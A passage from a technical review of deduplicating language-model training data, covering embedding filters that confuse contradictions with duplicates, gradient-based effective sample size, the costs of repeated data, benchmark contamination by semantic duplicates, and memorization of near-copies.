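Like the word-matching methods, embeddings can place a contradiction closer to the original than they place a paraphrase. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found that in naturally written examples, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, while faithful rewrites shared about 6%. Frias also tested nine embedding setups on 20 originals, and the reversal moved the embedding less than the rewrite did in all 180 comparisons. In one test pair, an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness and an instruction to give it to them had a similarity of 0.96.

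Embeddings do carry some information about negation. When Frias matched the pairs for word overlap, reversals moved the embedding more than paraphrases in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the two best setups ranked paraphrases above reversals 79 to 90% of the time. Real text isn't matched this way, so a filter with one cutoff has to deal with reversals that score high and rewrites that score low. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, includes a filter that drops documents as redundant at a similarity of 0.95. In Frias's tests, it dropped the disagreeing document 20 to 90% of the time. The tests used only ten pairs per condition and one annotator, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction fits older findings about negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem to the way embedding models learn a word's meaning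 from the words around it, since opposites tend to occur in the same surroundings.

Embedding models also handle numbers poorly, which can make it hard to detect a contradiction that changes only a year. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 embedding models could retrieve text with the right numerical detail. They averaged 54%, where guessing would give 50%, and did no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers, such as years. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that many models place numbers according to shared digits rather than value. By either measure, 2014 and 2016 should be close, since they share three digits and differ in value by only two.

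### Thresholds and chains

No single cutoff suits all text. Li and colleagues point out that technical documents share so much terminology that their similarity scores cluster near any high cutoff, so a fixed cutoff removes too many of them. The similarity scale also differs between embedding models, and one of the four models they tried was wrong on more than 40% of its high-similarity pairs. Frias found that the best cutoff moved by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on whether the pairs shared many words or few. A cutoff of 0.85 in one pipeline and 0.95 in another is therefore weak evidence of which is stricter.

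*FineWeb2* (2025) describes running MinHash separately on each language in its corpus, so the program never compares a text with its translation. Multilingual embedding models could make that comparison, but the Meituan error rates come from English pages and may not hold across languages.

Merging linked pairs into clusters, as most MinHash pipelines do, can also group documents whose embedding similarity is below the threshold. If A and B have a similarity of 0.95, the angle between their embeddings is about 18 degrees. If B and C are equally close, the angle between A and C can be as much as 36 degrees, which is a similarity of only 2 × 0.95² − 1 = 0.81. With a cutoff of 0.85, two links can join documents with a similarity of about 0.45. These are worst cases, but a large corpus contains many documents that lie between two others and can link them.

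There are two known ways to limit how often chains of matches group texts that aren't close to each other. One is to find tightly connected communities in the network of matches and cut the stray links between them. The other is to compare each new text only with those already kept. If A is kept and B is deleted as its duplicate, C is also kept unless it is close to A, even if it is close to B. But the result then depends on the order in which the texts are processed.

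### Copies and independent reports

The independent bridge report is a different problem, because a filter that matched it with the original would be working as intended, and a better embedding model would be more likely to match them. Abbas and colleagues make a similar distinction between altered versions of one image and separate images of similar things, such as photographs of two golden retrievers in different parks. As they loosened the threshold, their matches shifted from the first kind toward the second. None of these studies counted how many independent reports a text pipeline deletes.

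One option is to train a detector on common origin instead of similar meaning. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, did this with old American newspapers, which printed a lot of news agency copy. For their evaluation, annotators sorted the front-page articles of hundreds of newspapers on four days in 1930, 1955 and 1974. Two articles counted as duplicates only if they came from the same source article. Separate articles on the same story didn't count, nor did articles that only shared a quotation.

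The researchers then trained two detectors on similar labels:

- A bi-encoder embeds each article separately, as in SemDeDup, but learns from labelled pairs to pull copies together and push other articles apart.
- The re-ranking method takes each article's nearest neighbours from a bi-encoder and has a second network read each pair side by side. This is more accurate but too slow for all pairs.

Each method's score measures how well its groups agreed with the annotators', where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The bi-encoder scored 91.5 and the re-ranking method 93.7, against 73.7 for hashing and 75.0 for comparing word sequences directly. Scanning errors and local editors' cuts had left true copies sharing only 23% of their five-word sequences on average, which explains why the wording-based methods scored lower. The bi-encoder also takes little compute, having deduplicated 10 million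 articles on one graphics processor in under 12 hours.

This is good evidence that a program can separate copies from other reporting on the same event. But most of the copies were shortened or garbled rather than reworded, so they still contained stretches of the source's wording. A complete rewrite would remove that wording, and the detector would have to rely on meaning.

These findings suggest the following outcomes if an ordinary embedding filter is run on the bridge texts. The outcomes are predictions, since the exact scores would depend on the model.

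| Text | Likely similarity to the original | Strict cutoff | Loose cutoff | Is it a repeat of the same claim from the same source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | Removed | Removed | Yes |
| Light edit | Very high | Removed | Removed | Yes |
| Contradiction | Very high | Probably removed | Removed | No, the date is different |
| Paraphrase | High | Probably kept | Removed | Yes |
| Independent report | High | Probably kept | Removed | No, it is separate evidence |
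| Translation | Depends on the model's languages | Probably kept | Possibly removed | Yes |

A strict cutoff would probably delete the contradiction and leave the paraphrase. Loosening it enough to delete the paraphrase would also delete the second reporter's account.

### Whole documents or single claims

The bridge texts are single sentences, which makes them unusually easy to match. Most claims sit inside longer documents about something else, and averaging the embeddings of a document's chunks hides them. Suppose two articles have ten chunks each, and any two different chunks have a similarity of 0.3, whichever article they come from. The averaged embeddings then have a similarity of 30/37, or 0.81. If the two articles share one chunk word for word, this rises only to 30.7/37, or 0.83. A sentence about the Harrow Bridge in a long article on local politics would make even less difference.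 Some detectors also ignore text late in an article. The bi-encoder that Silcock and colleagues trained, for example, uses only the first 512 tokens.

Comparing smaller units of text helps with this. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes splitting a large library of scanned books by subtopic into 1.39 billion paragraphs, with a median length of 435 characters, and looking for near-duplicates among them. Repeated paragraphs are generally marked and left in place so that users can decide what to do with them.

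The smallest useful unit for deduplication is a single claim. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DecomposeRL*, removed repeated claims from a training set for automatic fact-checking. They pooled about 155,000 claims from 14 existing datasets, filtered them, and ran MinHash with a Jaccard cutoff of 0.7. This missed pairs that stated the same claim in different words, so they added an embedding pass that dropped any claim with a cosine similarity of 0.70 or more to one already kept. They used a higher cutoff of 0.90 to remove training claims that overlapped with the test sets.

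A similarity cutoff of 0.70 will catch many paraphrases, but it probably also catches claims with different meanings. Fact-checking datasets contain both true and false claims about the same people and events. In Frias's audit of a working system, all 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning scored at least 0.83. The embedding models were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but deduplication at 0.70 could easily delete a claim as a duplicate of its denial. A second check by a model that judges whether one claim implies the other might prevent this. Frias tried a ready-made model of that kind, which did well on the first set of examples but scored close to chance on a separately written set.

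Roy Dipta and colleagues also started with claims already written as short statements. With a web corpus, a program would first have to split each document into claims and rewrite each one to stand alone, for instance by adding the name of the bridge and the year to "it closed that spring." This rewriting can introduce new differences in wording. *DnDScore* (2024), a study of how to check facts in long model-written answers, includes a test of a filter that removes repeated claims after several ways of splitting and rewriting. More repeats got through when a model added context to the text before splitting it, because the same added information appeared in slightly different words each time. The pipeline would then need a rule for what to delete from a document that repeats one known claim and makes ten new ones. None of the pretraining pipelines above attempts this.

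## Does a reworded document train a model like a repeated one?

Removing paraphrases saves computation without much harm to the model only if the model learns little from them that it wouldn't learn from the originals. Kazdan and colleagues argue that this depends on how capable the model is. In their account, training on a page and training on its translation have largely different effects on a weak model but much the same effect on a capable one.

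### Comparing gradients

Suppose the training program takes one step of size η on document x. The loss on another document y then changes by about

−η · g(x; θ) · g(y; θ).

If the gradients for x and y have the same length and direction, a training step on x lowers the loss on y about as much as a step on y would. If they are at right angles, the step on x leaves the loss on y about the same. The cosine similarity of the gradients therefore measures how well training on one document can substitute for training on the other.

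Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 English texts from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated collection of educational web pages, and cut each to at most 2,000 tokens. They made six altered versions of every text:

- one with about 5% of the characters replaced at random;
- one with about 5% of the words deleted;
- one with every other character capitalized;
- machine translations into Chinese, French and German.

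They compared the gradient of each text with the gradients of its altered versions in a range of models, using pairs of unrelated English texts as a baseline. In the weaker models, several kinds of altered version were no closer to the original than an unrelated English text was, and some were further away. The gradients in these models mostly reflected the text's language or its use of capital letters. In the more capable models, the altered versions were consistently closer to the original than unrelated texts were.

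The researchers computed the probability that an altered version's gradient is closer to the original's than an unrelated text's gradient is. Early in training, this was about 0.5, no better than chance. It rose as training went on, and larger models reached any given level in fewer steps.

This is good evidence that capable models respond to content across languages, but weaker evidence about paraphrases. Typos, missing words and odd capitals leave the wording mostly intact, so only the translations test a real change of wording. Even translations tend to keep the facts in their original order, which a free paraphrase may change.

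The order of information in a text can greatly affect what a model learns from it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimates how much a training text affects the probability of a given completion. Texts had high influence when material related to the prompt came before material related to the completion, and much less when the order was reversed. In a 52-billion-parameter model, swapping the English and Mandarin halves of translation examples reduced their influence at least tenfold. By analogy, "The Harrow Bridge closed on 3 March 2014" trains a model to produce the date from the bridge's name, while "On 3 March 2014 the town closed the Harrow Bridge" mainly trains it to produce the name from the date, though the two sentences have the same meaning.

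### The effective number of documents

To work out what aligned gradients do to a whole corpus, Kazdan and colleagues split each document's gradient into three parts:

g(x) = μ + δ_z + ξ_x.

Here μ is the average gradient over all documents, δ_z is what documents with the meaning z have in common beyond that average, and ξ_x is the remainder, which comes from the particular wording. They define ρ as the share of the variation that comes from meaning:

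ρ = E‖δ_z‖² / E‖g(x) − μ‖².

Under the paper's assumptions, ρ is roughly the expected cosine similarity between the gradients of two texts with the same meaning, after subtracting μ from both. If ρ is 0, the two texts have no more in common as training signals than two unrelated texts, and if ρ is 1, the wording makes no difference.

Now let K be the number of distinct meanings in the corpus, all equally common, and suppose that training draws n documents at random. Averaging their gradients gives an estimate of μ, and repetition makes that estimate less precise. Write σ² for the average squared length of g(x) − μ. The derivation has four steps:

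1. If no two documents were related, the estimate's expected squared error would be σ²/n.
2. In fact, two randomly drawn documents have the same meaning with probability 1/K. When they do, the expected product of their deviations from μ is ρσ². Otherwise it is zero.
3. The squared error is the sum of n² products of deviations, divided by n². Of these, n multiply a document by itself and contribute σ² each. The other n(n − 1) contribute ρσ²/K each on average. The total is (σ²/n) · (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K).
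4. A sample of m unrelated documents would have an expected squared error of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K).

With n = 1,000,000 documents and K = 100,000 meanings, each meaning occurs ten times on average, and (n − 1)/K is almost exactly 10. If ρ is 0.1, the denominator is 2 and the million documents are equivalent to about 500,000 unrelated ones. If ρ is 0.5, the denominator is 6 and they are equivalent to about 167,000. The table also shows the effect of drawing ten times as many training documents from the same 100,000 meanings.

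| ρ | n = 1 million | n = 10 million | Upper limit, K/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 500,000 | 909,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 167,000 | 196,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 91,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

If ρ rises with capability, as the gradient experiment suggests, the same corpus contains fewer effective documents for a more capable model. The values of ρ here are illustrative. Kazdan and colleagues measured the similarity of whole gradients without subtracting μ, so their results are not direct estimates of ρ.

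Real meanings aren't equally common either. If each meaning z accounts for a share w_z of the documents, the effective number of meanings, 1/Σw_z², replaces K. A single meaning that made up 1% of a corpus would add 0.0001 to that sum, so the effective number could be at most 10,000, however varied the other 99% was.

The formula measures how much variety a corpus has, which matters for general ability. For belief, the same arithmetic suggests that a large set of paraphrases could train a model mainly toward what they have in common, even if each one mostly trains it toward its own wording. When a model trains on m paraphrases, the parts of their gradients that come from shared meaning add up, while the parts that come from wording partly cancel. In the summed gradient, the squared length of the shared part grows as m²ρ, and that of the wording part as m(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.1, meaning accounts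 for 10% of the squared length for one paraphrase, 53% for ten and 92% for a hundred. This conclusion is an inference from the three-part split, and it ignores that gradients shrink as the model learns. The shared part also includes everything the documents have in common, which may be much more than one claim.

### Close neighbours in web text

How much this matters depends on how many semantic duplicates remain after ordinary deduplication. Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for about 190 million documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup. They drew random subsets of 10,000 to 100 million documents, found each document's nearest neighbour in its subset, and measured how far the pair's cosine similarity fell below 1.

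The average gap shrinks as a collection grows because the space fills up. If the embeddings of N documents were spread evenly in d dimensions, the gap would fall in proportion to N^(−2/d), which is a power law. The measured gaps followed a power law at moderate sizes but shrank much faster above roughly 10 million documents. In Recycling-the-Web, a synthetic corpus of 44 million documents, this faster shrinking began at about 1 million documents. Synthetic text therefore seems to run out of new content sooner.

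They also propose a way to estimate the effective number of meanings from these similarities. Suppose that a share q of the documents in a sample have a partner with the same meaning. Let m₊ be the typical similarity between partners, and m₀ the typical nearest-neighbour similarity for documents without one. The average nearest-neighbour similarity M is then (1 − q)m₀ + q·m₊, which gives

q = (M − m₀)/(m₊ − m₀) and K_eff = (N − 1)/(−ln(1 − q)).

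For example, a sample of a million documents might have m₀ = 0.70 and M = 0.73. If partners have a similarity of 1, then q is 0.10 and K_eff is about 9.5 million. If partners have a similarity of only 0.9, as paraphrases might, q is 0.15 and K_eff falls to about 6.2 million. The estimate therefore depends on the similarity the embedding model assigns to true semantic duplicates, and Kazdan and colleagues suggest calibrating it on known pairs such as translations.

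Close neighbours can also be pages that state different facts in the same template, like the tax-rate pages that Li and colleagues found, so some of the crowding in FineWeb-Edu-Dedup may not come from paraphrases.

### The cost of exact repeats

Most experiments on the harm from repetition use exact copies. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiments, 90% of the tokens came from text the model saw once and 10% from a small pool it saw many times. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when the pool was 0.1% of the data and the model saw it about 100 times. It then performed about as well as a model half its size.

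They suggest that memorizing the pool is worth it as far as the training loss is concerned. An 800-million-parameter model typically has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a 400-million-parameter model about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth perfectly, but this takes up so much capacity that it does only as well as the smaller model on everything else. Its average loss is

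0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is slightly better than 2.0. Training therefore rewards the change even though the model gets worse at new text. A tiny pool takes little capacity to memorize, and a large pool repeated only a few times is too much to memorize, so the damage peaks in between.

Repeated data hurt copying more than overall performance. When 3% of the tokens were repeats, at the most harmful repeat count, the overall loss rose as much as if the model's size had been divided by at most 1.15. On a copying test that used the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times in a row, the effect was like dividing the model's size by up to three.

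Hernandez and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so the largest models had relatively little for their size. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* describes a newer version of the experiment in which larger models get more text, with 20 tokens per parameter as the standard amount. Repeats again made up 10% of the tokens.

| | 34 million parameters | 344 million parameters |
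|---|---|---|
| Most harmful number of repeats | About 1,400 | About 155 |
| Size of the repeated pool | About 50,000 tokens | About 4.5 million tokens |
| Computation that would reach the same loss without repeats | 81% | 67% |

Across all the models and training lengths, the most harmful number of repeats raised the loss by 1.0 to 4.2%. In the largest model, this was equivalent to wasting a third of the computation. The fitted trend would put the most harmful number at about seven repeats for a model with 8 billion parameters, but such a model is 23 times larger than any in the experiment. Each setting also had only one training run.

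Repeats can be nearly as good as new text when there are few of them and they are spread across the whole corpus. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. On average, repeated tokens were worth half as much as new ones after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Concentrating the same number of repeated tokens in fewer documents made the loss worse.

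Compared with training on the same amount of new text, the extra loss mostly depended on a single quantity,

z = (R − 1) · N/U,

for R passes over U unique tokens by a model with N parameters. The extra loss grew roughly as z^1.07. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also reports that each further pass does more damage than the last.

These results are specific to pretraining. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on long written-out reasoning can work better with repeated passes over a small set than with one pass over a larger set.

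### Why larger models lost more

In their own training experiment, Kazdan and colleagues drew documents at random from pools of between 100,000 and 100 million, and trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on them. For comparison, they trained the same models on text with almost no repeats. Small models did about as well as usual even with small pools. Larger models fell further and further behind. The fractional increase in loss followed

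Δ ≈ a · C^β · K^(−γ),

where C is the computation used, K is the size of the pool, and a, β and γ are fitted constants, with γ close to 1. The formula predicted the final losses with an average error of 0.77%, or 0.90% when they replaced the true K with the estimate from embeddings. A developer who forecast a large model's loss from small models trained on the same limited pool would be too optimistic.

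Kazdan and colleagues used exact copies in these runs as a deliberately pessimistic stand-in for semantic duplicates, because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates. Paraphrases would probably do less harm than exact copies, since memorizing one wording doesn't bring the loss on another to zero.

The runs also don't show that ρ rises with scale. Kazdan and colleagues cite how the loss depends on compute as support for that idea, but two identical documents have identical gradients in any model, so ρ was in effect 1 throughout. A simpler explanation is that the larger models were trained on the same documents more often. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model trains on 680 million tokens and the largest on 6.9 billion. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, the smallest model makes about 7 passes over the smallest pool and the largest makes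 69. The largest model also has ten times as many parameters per unique token, so its z is more than 100 times higher. That increase alone would be expected to produce a much bigger penalty, without any change in how paraphrases affect the model.

### Pretraining on machine rewrites

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, compared rewrites with repeats more directly, using models with 14 to 600 million parameters. They either repeated the original training documents or added up to 16 rewrites of each, produced by a small language model, and estimated how much new text would have had the same effect as the additions.

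With either method, the benefit levelled off as they added more. Their fitted formula gives the most that unlimited repeats or rewrites could be worth, as a multiple of the original corpus. At 20 tokens per parameter, the limits are approximately:

| Model size | Repeats | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million parameters | 4 | 0.7 |

Rewrites were clearly better for models below about 50 million parameters, while repeats were clearly better above about 190 million. Qin and colleagues extrapolate from this and expect rewrites to be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. Larger models gained less from rewording, which fits the claim that reworded text is more redundant for them.

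But redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because a completely redundant rewrite would be worth as much as an exact repeat, and for the larger models these rewrites were worth less. The rewriting model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and it turned pages into questions, tables, FAQs, and mathematical or encyclopedic text. Errors and changes of style could easily have made the rewrites less useful for the test, which was predicting ordinary web pages. The extrapolation also calls for caution because the two main studies disagree about repeats. Chai and Xiong found that a repeated token gains value as the number of tokens per parameter rises, while in the formula that Qin and colleagues fitted, it loses value.

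### Fine-tuning on copies and variants of test questions

The closest comparison of copies with semantic duplicates comes from research on contaminated benchmarks, where test questions appear in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, which have the same content as a test question but different wording. They searched all of the data used after pretraining and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming contest site CodeForces. Standard filters caught few of these duplicates. The best single filter caught 6.5% of those for CodeForces, and all the filters together caught 11% for CodeForces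 and 0.6% for MBPP.

Their definition of a semantic duplicate covers more than rewording. A training item counts as a duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the item would be enough to solve the question, even if the story or the names are different.

They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on either exact copies or semantic duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark, and tested it on both halves. They did this with MBPP, MuSR (reasoning problems told as stories), and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). The last column below shows the difference between the model's scores on the two halves, which roughly measures what it learned about particular questions rather than about that type of question.

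| Benchmark (accuracy before) | Training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (66.0%) | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 0.6 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates, three versions | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | About −0.4 |
| MBPP (46.4%) | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 14.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 1.5 |
| ZebraLogic (36.9%) | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 5.0 |
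| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases only | 39.2% | 36.2% | 3.0 |
| ZebraLogic | Shuffled, substituted and paraphrased | 28.0% | 28.4% | −0.4 |

On MuSR, copies and semantic duplicates both raised accuracy by about 20 points, and accuracy improved as much on unseen questions as on seen ones. The model seems to have learned how to approach this type of problem, perhaps partly from the worked solutions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the training items. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether rewording conveys a particular document's content as well as copying does.

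The difference between exact copies and semantic duplicates is clearer on MBPP. Exact copies mostly taught the model the particular exercises, while semantic duplicates helped it almost as much with exercises it hadn't seen as with the ones they duplicated. Semantic duplicates also raised its score on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, which exact copies did not.

The ZebraLogic condition with only paraphrases is the closest to plain rewording. It raised accuracy on the seen half by 2.3 points, compared with 11.5 for exact copies. However, Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half of the ZebraLogic test set, which makes any comparison harder to interpret. The control benchmarks for MuSR and ZebraLogic were also weak. In addition, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, so full training might give different results.

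A further experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP question. They applied that rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four variants of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen questions than after training on ordinary examples alone. The effects of semantic duplicates and exact copies on those questions did not differ significantly in any of the three models.

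Training on items that merely had similar embeddings did not produce these gains. Fine-tuning on the nearest non-duplicates changed MuSR accuracy by less than three points in either direction, though even the nearest had a similarity of only about 0.4. For ZebraLogic, most near matches were much simpler puzzles of the same type, and training on the closest items lowered accuracy from 36.9% to 22.9%.

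## Does deduplication stop models memorizing text?

Removing exact copies makes a model far less likely to recite its training text, but some recitation remains, and near-copies explain much of it. Paraphrases seem to matter much less, at least in the fairly small models tested so far.

### The early evidence

In 2021, Lee and colleagues argued for deduplication by training three models with 1.5 billion parameters each: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and counted a token as memorized if it belonged to a 50-token passage that occurs word for word in the training data.

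| Training data | Memorized tokens after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Without near-duplicates | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Without repeated passages | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication cut memorized output by a factor of 6 to 14, although the passage filter removed only about 7% of C4's tokens. Some memorization remained, though. When prompted with the first 32 tokens of a training document that had near-duplicates, the model trained on the original C4 closely reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. The two models trained on deduplicated data still copied such continuations more often than those of unique documents.

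Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, help explain why removing copies works so well. They counted how often 100-character passages occurred in a web corpus and how often models trained on it regenerated them. The models generated passages that occurred ten times in the corpus about 1,000 times as often as passages that occurred once. If output were proportional to the number of copies, the ratio would be ten. Over this range, the rate at which models regenerate a passage grows roughly with the cube of its number of copies.

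This comparison is between different passages, and those that people copy often, such as a software licence, may also be easier to predict. Retraining a model on deduplicated data is a cleaner test. Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each of two models that Lee's group had trained. The model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data, while the one trained without repeated passages produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

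Memorization doesn't grow this steeply in every test. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports that when a standard model has to continue repeated book excerpts from a prompt, its success grows only with the logarithm of the number of repetitions and then levels off. The prompt in this test supplies the start of the excerpt, which a model writing freely would have to produce itself.

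Kandpal and colleagues also tried membership attacks, which use the probabilities a model gives to a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. They scored each attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC reached 0.90 for passages with many copies and was close to 0.5 for passages that occurred once. Deduplication lowered the AUC of two of the three attacks, from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68. The third, which compares the model's probabilities with those of another model, hardly changed (0.88 to 0.87). A model trained on deduplicated text recites much less, but an attacker can still identify a good part of what it recites.

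### What survives exact removal

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested exact removal more directly. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those 50-token passages and trained a new model from scratch.

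The new model still completed about 40% of them. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for near-duplicates of a few of these passages, chosen at random, and found some for every one. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a memorized passage, the resulting model completed about 1% of the passages, and more of these were patterns that a model could continue without having memorized them, such as counting in Roman numerals. Applying a filter that strict to a whole corpus would delete a lot of unrelated text.

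Other work also links memorization to near-copies. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites evidence that most of the passages models seem to memorize from only a few copies have near-duplicates in the training data or follow a template. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that the numbers of exact and near-duplicates predicted which chatbot conversations a 1.4-billion-parameter model would memorize, with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.79 for features based on the model's loss. Much of the memorized text is of little interest. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the exact-removal test on a small Olmo model, mentions licences and other boilerplate as the most common examples.

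### How much an altered copy counts

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, put a number on the effect of near-copies. Their procedure had six steps:

1. They had a language model write 200 passages of 100 tokens each.
2. They picked half of the passages at random to go into the training data, a set of 100 public-domain books with 8.8 million tokens in total.
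3. They inserted each chosen passage ten times into one book, once exactly and nine times in altered form.
4. They trained an existing model further on the books, in a single pass.
5. They ran a membership attack on the original wording of all 200 passages and recorded the AUC.
6. They repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies, to find the number ν that gave the same AUC.

The exact-copy equivalent of one altered copy is then

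e = (ν − 1)/(10 − 1).

In one run, an exact copy plus nine versions with 10 of their 100 tokens changed had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies. Subtracting 1 for the exact copy, which was always present, leaves 5.36, so each altered copy had 5.36/9, or about 0.60, of the effect of an exact one.

The table gives averages over five runs for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. For plausible replacements, a second model proposed words that would fit the sentence.

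| Replacements per 100 tokens | e, plausible words | e, random words |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B gave similar results. At 10 replacements, e ranged from 0.60 to 0.65 across the four models, and at 50 it was still 0.13 to 0.19. Word order also mattered, since reversing the relative order of a tenth of all token pairs lowered e to about 0.53.

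Across the different kinds of alteration, a copy with about 10% of its tokens changed contributed 0.6 to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Imperial College London's summary of the study, Ntumba's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, gives this range as 60 to 80% and describes "partially modified or reworded" text as contributing nearly as much as exact copies. That description is fair for light edits but too strong for paraphrases, which contributed much less.

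A rise in AUC also doesn't mean the model can recite the passage. After training on ten exact copies, GPT-Neo was prompted with the first half of each passage and reproduced the second half exactly for only 4 passages in 100. BLEU measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's continuations averaged 0.18 after ten exact copies, 0.11 after one exact copy and nine versions with 10 replacements each, and 0.06 after one exact copy alone. Near-copies therefore also make recitation more likely, but the model was still far from reciting most of these passages word for word.

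### Shared words or shared meaning?

Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memorization depends mainly on shared wording. When 10 tokens were replaced, using words that fit the sentence instead of random ones raised e by 0.11. Replacing five more tokens cancelled that gain. The curve also looked much the same when the original passages were close to nonsense, so altered copies can reinforce one another without a coherent meaning.

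They then replaced the nine altered copies with nine paraphrases generated by one of three language models. The table compares the paraphrases with random replacements. A passage of 100 tokens contains 97 overlapping four-token sequences.

| Altered version | Four-token sequences shared with the original | e |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 8 | 0.13 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 16 | 0.21 |
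| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 29 | 0.34 |
| 25 random replacements | 33 | 0.29 |
| 20 random replacements | 42 | 0.34 |
| 15 random replacements | 53 | 0.43 |

Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording contributed more to memorization. A copy with 15 words replaced with random ones, which often makes little sense, contributed more than any of the paraphrases. However, the GPT-4o paraphrases had a slightly larger effect than their overlap with the original would suggest. They matched the copies with 20 random replacements while sharing fewer sequences with the original. Meaning may have a small effect of its own, or GPT-4o may have left some passages almost unchanged, since the overlap varied a lot between passages.

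Every condition included an exact copy, so the experiment measured how much paraphrases reinforce wording that the model has already been trained on. It didn't test whether paraphrases alone would teach a model the original wording. Shilov and colleagues note that the small models and short period of further training may have limited the effect of meaning on memorization.

### Near-copies in a deduplicated corpus

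Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens, to find out how common near-copies are. Its makers had already removed documents whose 13-token sequences had a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 with those of another document, which cut the source data by about half. More than 700,000 passages of 100 tokens still occurred at least 1,000 times each.

The researchers took 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times and looked for near-copies that differed by a limited number of edits (token insertions, deletions or substitutions). They scanned 5% of the corpus and scaled up the counts. The average passage had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. In training tests on real near-copies from the corpus, e was 0.71 for those within 10 edits and 0.32 for those 41 to 50 edits away.

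If each of the 4,000 closest versions counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, together they would count as 2,400 exact copies, which is more than the actual exact copies contribute. This assumes that the values add up, which nobody has checked for more than nine altered copies. These passages are also among the most repeated in the corpus, so they are weak evidence about ordinary text. One typical source was a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow a template and differ only in the name and a few facts. Deleting such near-copies would also delete facts, as with the tax-rate pages.

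The usual filter for repeated 50-token passages would leave many of the near-copies in place. The researchers estimate that about 2,500 per passage would remain within 20 edits of the original, and 6,000 within 30. A real filter might remove somewhat more, because they counted only matches with the passage itself, not matches among its near-copies.

### Why gradients can follow meaning when memorization follows wording

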